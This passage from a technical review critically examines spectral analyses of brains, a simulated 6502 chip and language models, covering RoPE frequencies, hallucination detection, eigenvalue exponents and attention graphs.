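Even when a current reaches neurons, it may not strengthen their natural rhythm. In *Brain stimulation competes with ongoing oscillations for control of spike timing*, Krause, Vieira and colleagues (2022) recorded from neurons in awake monkeys. Stimulation readily entrained neurons that had been firing independently of the brain's own rhythm, but it often made the timing of neurons that already followed that rhythm closely less regular.

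A neuron's preference for one phase can be drawn as an arrow, with a longer arrow for a stronger preference. If the current adds an arrow of length 0.2 to a neuron that had no preference, the neuron ends up with a preference of 0.2. If the brain's own rhythm had already given the neuron an arrow of length 0.5 in the opposite direction, the same current reduces its preference to 0.3. A change in behaviour after 40 Hz stimulation could therefore come from disrupting natural gamma rather than boosting it.

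Light can also cause the opposite problem, making neurons fire together more than they normally would. *Seizure-Inducible Risks of In Vivo Optogenetic Manipulations* (2026) found that a single round of stimulation in any of four brain areas could cause seizure-like activity in mice. The light was no stronger than researchers commonly use.

An imposed rhythm can also have an effect that the natural rhythm doesn't. *Innovations in noninvasive sensory stimulation treatments to combat Alzheimer’s disease* (2025) describes an experiment in which driving hippocampal neurons in mice at 40 Hz greatly reduced amyloid beta, a protein linked to Alzheimer's disease. This doesn't show that the natural gamma rhythm keeps the protein low in healthy animals.

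A better test would remove natural gamma while leaving everything else unchanged. This is very hard because gamma depends on inhibition, and weakening inhibition also changes how much neurons fire. *Attentional selection and communication through coherence* says that Fries's theory still lacks definitive causal evidence.

### Spectral analysis of a computer chip

Nobody can check an explanation of a brain rhythm against a known design. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, therefore applied standard neuroscience methods to a chip that engineers fully understand. The chip, the MOS 6502, powered the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, an Atari games console. Other researchers had mapped its 3,510 main transistors from microscope photographs and built a simulation that gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire. Jonas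 and Kording recorded the simulated chip as it started Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

A good explanation of the chip would describe how it fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out. It would also explain how transistors form logic gates, gates form adders, and adders help execute instructions.

For the spectral analysis, Jonas and Kording imitated the local field potential, the combined voltage that an electrode picks up from the tissue around it. They added up transistor switching in each of several regions of the chip, smoothed the result and computed its power spectrum. Power fell with frequency roughly as a power law, much like the brain's aperiodic background, and different regions had different rhythms. The smoothing may have caused part of the fall at the highest frequencies. They had expected much sharper peaks from a chip.

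These rhythms were side effects of the computation, and their frequencies revealed little about how information moved through the chip. A neuroscientist might still have taken them as clues to what each region does or how the regions communicate. The chip has only one type of transistor, so it didn't need different kinds of parts to produce different frequencies.

The other methods also found orderly patterns:

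| Method | Result | What the chip's design shows |
|---|---|---|
| Disable one transistor at a time | 186 transistors were necessary for only one of the games | They belong to general circuits, such as adders |
| Compare a transistor's switching with pixel brightness | A few transistors responded strongly to brightness | The examples had no direct role in setting it |
| Granger causality (does one signal's past help predict another?) | The accumulator, which holds results, did not affect the registers in Pitfall | It does affect them |
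| Reduce all activity to six components | Some components followed the clock and the signal for reading and writing memory | Both signals are real, but they don't explain how the chip processes information |

The chip can't run without its clock, a rhythm that sets when each step happens. Stopping the clock would stop every game, so an ablation would correctly show that the rhythm is necessary, but not how the chip adds two numbers.

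### Is a chip a fair test?

Jonas and Kording raise several objections themselves. Neurons are partly random, they work in parallel, and each has far more inputs than a transistor. Evolution also produces different designs than a small team of engineers does. Jonas and Kording reply that many of the differences should make the chip easier to understand, since it is small and deterministic and researchers can record or change any part of it.

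Jonas and Kording's search for transistors that belong to one game was a less fair test, and likely to mislead, because the chip runs whatever program is in memory. Most of what distinguishes Donkey Kong from Pitfall therefore lies outside its transistors. Jonas and Kording accept that large mammalian brains have much more specialised parts than the chip, which could make damage to a brain area more informative.

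They also describe their use of the methods as naïve. They recorded only the start of each game, with no player and no control over the program. If the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation, disabling transistors would have been more informative, and they could have used the knowledge that processors contain adders to decide what to look for. The study is therefore strong evidence that these analyses can produce convincing patterns without providing an explanation, but weaker evidence that neuroscientists with better experiments would fail.

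### What carries over to artificial networks

Researchers can record and alter every unit of an artificial network, as Jonas and Kording could with the chip, but their results show that complete access is not enough to explain how a system computes. Besides this access, Nanda and colleagues had a network with a single task and an exact formula to compare with its weights. A language model reading ordinary text is more like the chip starting a game, because both run many computations at once.

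Interventions are much cleaner in a network than in a brain. Nobody can remove only the gamma rhythm from a living cortex, and a network with fixed weights doesn't adapt to the damage, as a brain may. But an intervention can still drive a network in unnatural ways. For example, Feucht and colleagues shifted Llama's calendar answers only when they greatly strengthened the waves, so we can't infer from the size of that effect how much the waves contribute at their normal strength.

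Unlike the chip, a trained network has no design to check an explanation against. Jonas and Kording recommend testing analysis methods on systems that people already understand, and the small modular-addition networks can serve this purpose. A method for finding the frequencies a network uses should pick out the five key frequencies in Nanda and colleagues' network and reject the sixth peak in its embedding.

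## What do spectra across tokens, layers and principal directions show in language models?

Researchers also compute spectra of language model activations on ordinary text, along the tokens, across the layers and over the principal directions. Some of these spectra can predict properties such as a document's topic or how efficiently a model will train. Few of the studies test whether the model uses the patterns they find.

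### Slow and fast variation along a text

*Language Through a Prism* studied BERT, an early Google language model, on inputs of 512 tokens. Each of BERT's 768 coordinates has one value per token, and the researchers split each of these sequences into five frequency bands with a cosine transform, a close relative of the DFT. They then trained probes on individual filtered token vectors to predict a word's part of speech, the type of utterance (such as an apology) or the document's topic.

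| Band | Period stated in the paper | Period implied by its formula | Best for |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1–2 tokens | 2–8 tokens | Part of speech |
| Mid-high | 2–8 | 8–30 | |
| Mid | 8–32 | 31–114 | Type of utterance |
| Mid-low | 32–256 | 128–512 | |
| Low | 256 or more | 1,024 or more | Topic |

The stated periods are too short by a factor of about four. With one value per token, no wave can have a period below two tokens. The kth cosine in the paper's formula completes k/2 cycles over the 512-token text, so its period is 1,024/k tokens. The order of the bands is still right, but the periods in the band that the paper associates with sentences are closer to the length of a paragraph.

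Topic probes did much better on the low band than on the unfiltered vectors. A simple explanation is that the low band is little more than the average over the whole text, so its probe gets a summary of every word, while a probe on an unfiltered vector gets only one token. Averaging plain word vectors would also reveal a lot about the topic. The result therefore shows that a probe can find the topic in the low band, but not that BERT represents it with slow waves. Filtering BERT's input embeddings in the same way would show how much its layers add.

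The researchers also trained BERT with a filter that confined each group of coordinates to one frequency band. Accuracy rose from 32% to 51% on topics and from 47% to 54% on utterances, but fell from 95.9% to 94.4% on parts of speech. The comparison model had the same extra training, so the filter probably caused the improvement. This is evidence that imposing several timescales is useful, but it doesn't show that BERT already had them. The researchers also acknowledge that the filter's abrupt band edges can create artifacts, as ringing does in brain recordings.

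In *Spectral Probing* (2022), the probe learned which frequencies to keep on seven tasks in six languages. The learned filters performed better than the unfiltered embeddings and differed clearly between tasks about single tokens and tasks about whole sequences.

### Frequencies built into attention

Many current language models contain frequencies that their designers put there. Attention compares a query vector from the current token with a key vector from each earlier token. Rotary position encoding (RoPE) splits both vectors into pairs of coordinates and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. Only the difference between the two rotations affects the comparison, so the result depends on the distance d between the tokens. A pair that turns by g radians per token adds

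|q|·|k|·cos(g·d − φ)

to the attention score, where |q| and |k| are the lengths of the pair in the query and the key, and φ depends on their directions.

*Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues, 2024) studied rotary encodings in Google's Gemma 7B. These encodings rotate 128 pairs of dimensions in each attention head. The fastest pair completes a turn every 6.3 tokens, and the slowest takes roughly 60,000.

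A head can attend to the previous token by setting φ equal to g. With g = 1 and vectors of length 1, the score is 1 at distance 1 and 0.54 at distances 0 and 2, but it rises to 0.96 at distance 7. A pair with g = 0.5 scores −0.99 at distance 7, so using the two pairs together rules out the false match, much as using several frequencies does in the clock algorithm. In Gemma, the heads that relied on the fastest pairs did attend to the current or previous token, whatever the words were. Barbero and colleagues prove that a head without position encoding can't do this.

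Most of the length of Gemma's queries and keys was in the coordinate pairs that RoPE rotates most slowly. These pairs hardly rotate over the length of a normal passage, so a head can use them to match meanings at almost any distance. A large value at a low frequency therefore marks coordinates in which position has little effect, rather than a slow wave in the model's activity. The value vectors, which RoPE doesn't rotate, showed no such concentration, and this supports the interpretation.

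To test it, the researchers trained 2-billion-weight Gemma models from scratch and rotated only some of the pairs. The table gives perplexity, a measure of prediction error.

| Pairs rotated | Wiki | FlanV2 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 4.463 | 6.443 |
| Fastest 75% | 4.441 | 6.442 |
| Slowest 75% | 4.459 | 6.468 |
| Fastest 25% | 4.530 | 6.511 |
| None | 4.859 | 6.643 |

The models did not need the slowest rotations. The evidence that they need the fastest ones is weaker, because leaving those out hurt performance on only one dataset, and only slightly. The remaining pairs could have learned to serve the same function during training.

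Later studies support the link between frequency and function. *LeRoPE* (2026) reports that switching off the slowest rotations in a trained model does little harm to performance. According to *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage* (2026), Qwen2.5-1.5B's heavier use of slow pairs develops during training and holds for both general instructions and maths problems. In controlled experiments, training data with longer-range dependencies led models to use lower frequencies. *AdaRoPE* (2026) finds that the useful frequencies depend on how far back a head must attend. The most direct test is in *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* (2025), where controlling the frequencies available to a one-head transformer also controlled which tasks it did well.

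### Do attention heads act like wavelets?

A wavelet is a wave that covers only part of a sequence, so a set of wavelets of different widths can describe both local detail and broad trends. In *Beyond Position*, Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2025) argue that attention heads in models with RoPE develop into a similar set. For 500 sequences from Wikipedia, they treated each head's attention weights as a signal along the text and computed its power spectrum. The lowest quarter of the frequency range held 60–80% of the power.

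Attention weights are never negative, so no frequency can have more power than frequency zero. It is therefore unsurprising that most of the power is at low frequencies, even before training. In Pythia 6.9B, the low band held 77% of the power before training and 60% afterwards.

Ruscio and colleagues also found that heads with more concentrated attention had more spread-out spectra. The uncertainty principle applies to any list of numbers (a single 1 among zeros, for example, has a flat spectrum), so this finding does not support their conclusion that the models had learned to obey it. An inverse wavelet transform can likewise reconstruct any list, so their almost perfect reconstruction of the attention patterns from wavelets would be expected whatever the models had learned.

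The mathematics alone doesn't establish the study's claim that RoPE makes attention unusually stable, so the claim depends on experiments. The study measured how much the wavelet description changed when each text was shortened to a sample of half its tokens, with 0 meaning no change. The score was 0.038 for a Llama model with RoPE, 0.141 for GPT-2, 0.507 for BERT and 0.627 for a version of T5. But these models differ in size, training text and architecture as well as position encoding. The study also treats GPT-2 as having no position encoding, although it has learned position embeddings. For the fully trained Pythia 6.9B, which uses RoPE, one table gives a score of 0.062 and another gives 0.740. The comparison therefore can't show that RoPE is responsible for the stability.

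### A Fourier transform across layers

*LLM Hallucination Detection* (Li, Tu and colleagues, 2025) proposes HSAD, a method for detecting hallucinations, which are false or unsupported answers. At the last token of an answer, HSAD records four vectors in every layer: the attention output, the residual stream after adding it, the MLP output, and the residual stream after adding that. Llama 3.1-8B has 32 layers, so each coordinate has 128 values. HSAD applies a DFT to each coordinate's values, discards frequency zero and keeps only the largest remaining amplitude. A small neural network uses these amplitudes to classify the answer.

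Li and colleagues used four sets of 817 to 9,960 questions, with 70% of each for training, according to the Chinese version of their paper. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it differed too much from the reference answer, as measured by an automatic score. The table shows each detector's AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random hallucination above a random correct answer (50% for guessing).

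| Question set | Qwen2.5-7B, HSAD | Qwen2.5-7B, best of ten baselines | Llama 3.1-8B, HSAD | Llama 3.1-8B, best of ten baselines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 82.5% | 81.3% | 81.5% | 71.4% |
| TriviaQA | 92.1% | 73.4% | 86.7% | 80.2% |
| SciQ | 94.7% | 76.6% | 85.5% | 77.1% |
| NQ Open | 88.3% | 65.7% | 80.7% | 62.7% |

HSAD outperformed the baselines in every comparison, by about 13 points on average, but its classifier was trained on labelled answers. The baselines use signals such as the model's uncertainty, the agreement between repeated answers or the model's own assessment of its answer. The two that use internal activations, HaloScope and CCS, are designed to work without labels. The labels alone could explain much of HSAD's advantage. A fairer baseline would be a plain probe trained on the final layer's activations with the same labels, but Li and colleagues don't report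 one.

The meaning of "frequency" across layers is also unclear. A brain recording samples the same tissue repeatedly, while each layer of a language model has its own weights. A wave with a period of eight layers would not correspond to anything that repeats in time. Even if a coordinate only grows with depth, spectral leakage gives it power at many frequencies.

Another problem is that HSAD's lists alternate between running totals (two of the four vectors) and updates (the other two). If the totals are much larger, the values jump up and down at every step, producing a peak at period 2. For a total that grows steadily from zero, with negligible updates, the period-2 wave has about three times the amplitude of the next strongest. HSAD may therefore often measure the size of the residual stream in each coordinate, which a plain probe could read directly.

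Shuffling the layers would be a simple test of whether their order matters. If each layer's four vectors stay together, the amplitude at period 2 stays exactly the same, so a detector that relies on it would work as well as before. Li and colleagues don't report this test either. They did show that detection got worse when they replaced the DFT with each coordinate's maximum value and better when they sampled more layers, but neither result requires waves across depth.

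The Chinese version also reports that deleting coordinates with large spectral amplitudes made the model fail questions it had answered correctly, or switch from Chinese to English. These coordinates clearly matter, but they probably also have large activations. Deleting other coordinates with similarly large activations would show whether the spectral measure adds anything. HSAD may still be a good hallucination detector, but we can learn little from its scores about how hallucinations arise.

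### How fast the eigenvalues fall

In many networks, the jth largest variance along a principal direction is roughly proportional to 1/j^α, which is a power law. With α = 1, the tenth direction has a tenth of the variance of the first, and with α = 2, a hundredth. A small α means the activations spread over many directions. We can't tell from the exponent what those directions represent, because rotating all the activations together changes the directions but not the variances along them.

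The exponent can still be useful for monitoring training. *Spectral Lens* trained families of GPT-2-style models with different batch sizes (the amount of text used for each update). It measured α early in training, over a range of lower-ranked directions such as the 100th to the 200th. Models with a smaller α tended to need fewer tokens to reach a target loss. The average rank correlation within a family, where 1 means identical order, was 0.97 for 12-layer models and 0.95 for both 36-layer and 48-layer models.

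Each of these correlations rests on few points, at most six batch sizes in the 12-layer experiments and four in the 36-layer ones. Four points fall into perfect order by chance one time in 24. The model families are also successive versions of the same code, so they are not independent tests. On the other hand, the researchers tuned the learning rate for each batch size, and runs that differed only in their random seed had much more similar spectra than runs with different batch sizes. Spectra from the early and middle layers of the 36-layer models gave weak or inconsistent predictions. Anyone using the method would also want to know whether it predicts better than the early training loss, which takes no extra computation to record.

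To explain the result, the paper studies a small transformer trained on modular sequences, where the relevant Fourier waves are known. The transformer's activity concentrated on a few waves during training, and α predicted efficiency after about 20% of the run. A theory of simplified networks explains why a flatter spectrum can mean that less training remains. The theory doesn't identify what the language models learned, and the paper calls its toy models abstractions rather than faithful models of language.

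### An exponent for each prompt

Liu (2026), in *The Spectral Geometry of Thought*, fits an exponent to the activations from a single prompt and claims that the exponent distinguishes reasoning from recalling facts. Liu uses singular values, which are proportional to the square roots of the variances, so the exponent is half as large as in *Spectral Lens*. Liu reports that reasoning had a significantly lower exponent in nine of eleven models, but the paper's table shows this in only seven, and the other two significant differences went the opposite way. In seven models, the sign of the reported difference contradicts the two averages printed next to it.

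Prompt length could produce such differences by itself. The number of singular values can't exceed the number of tokens, so a short prompt gives a fit with very few points. If the largest singular value is 100 and all the others are 1, Liu's formula gives an exponent of 1.76 for 8 values and 0.30 for 60. In the five examples the paper describes in detail, the reasoning prompts had 46 to 71 tokens and the factual ones had 7 to 10. The responses were closer in length, at 125 to 150 tokens. When Liu analysed only the responses, reasoning had the *higher* exponent in all three Qwen base models.

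Liu claims that the exponent perfectly predicts whether an answer will be correct. On 200 problems, a classifier reached an AUC (the same measure as AUROC) of 1.000 in the late layers of Qwen2.5-7B. The AUC was already 0.937 at layer 0, before most of the model's computation. At that depth, the exponent depends mainly on the words and the length of the text, so the classifier may be identifying the kinds of problem that the model usually solves.

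The results on new problems support this suspicion. On 40 problems of four new kinds, the AUC fell to 0.600 for Qwen2.5-7B and to 0.44, below chance, for the 3-billion-weight version. Liu's explanation for the original result is that successful reasoning spreads activity over more directions, which lowers the exponent. But on the new problems, correct answers had a higher average exponent than incorrect ones in Qwen2.5-7B's last layer. Comparing problems of the same kind and length would be a much better test of both the prediction and the explanation.

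### Attention as a graph

Graph-spectral studies treat tokens as points and the attention between them as links of different strengths. If W is the matrix of link strengths and D is the diagonal matrix of each token's total link strength, the graph's Laplacian is L = D − W. Its eigenvectors are used the way sines and cosines are used in ordinary Fourier analysis, and on a ring with equal links they are sines and cosines. On any graph, an eigenvector with a small eigenvalue changes little between strongly linked tokens.

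The smallest eigenvalue is always zero. The second smallest, called the Fiedler value, measures how well connected the graph is. For three tokens in a row with links of strength 1, the Fiedler value is 1. Linking the two end tokens raises it to 3, and removing every link to one token lowers it to 0.

*Training-Free Spectral Fingerprints of Voice Processing in Transformers* (Noël, 2025) measures how this value changes when an active sentence becomes passive. The study covers three models and 20 languages, with at least ten sentence pairs per language. In Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini, the early-layer value fell by 0.446 in English and 0.134 in French, and changed by at most about 0.02 in the other languages. Noël links the English result to the model's focus on English. He also reports a correlation of −0.976 between the change in connectivity and the change in how well the model predicted the sentences.

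English alone could produce most of that correlation. If 19 languages showed no relation and English lay 20 standard deviations away from them on both measures, the correlation would still have a magnitude of about 0.95. Another of Noël's results shows how much one language can matter. The correlation between Phi-3-Mini's spectral changes and how finely its tokenizer splits each language is −0.44, but the rank correlation, which limits the influence of outliers, is +0.18. Recomputing the main correlation without English would show how much of it depends on English.

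Sentence length is a smaller concern, because Noël tried to keep the two sentences in each pair within two tokens of each other in length. Noël also switched off some attention heads and found that the Fiedler value changed. This value is computed from attention, so the change doesn't show that connectivity affects the model's predictions.

*A Graph Signal Processing Perspective on Numerical Sequence Representations* (2026) applies similar measures to models that continue sequences of numbers. Across model families, simpler sequences produced better-connected graphs and activations that varied more smoothly across them, and the differences became clearer with longer contexts. But simple sequences may repeat the same numbers more often, and repeated tokens start with identical embeddings. Shuffling each sequence would keep its numbers and length but destroy its rule, so any remaining difference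 could not come from the model inferring the rule.
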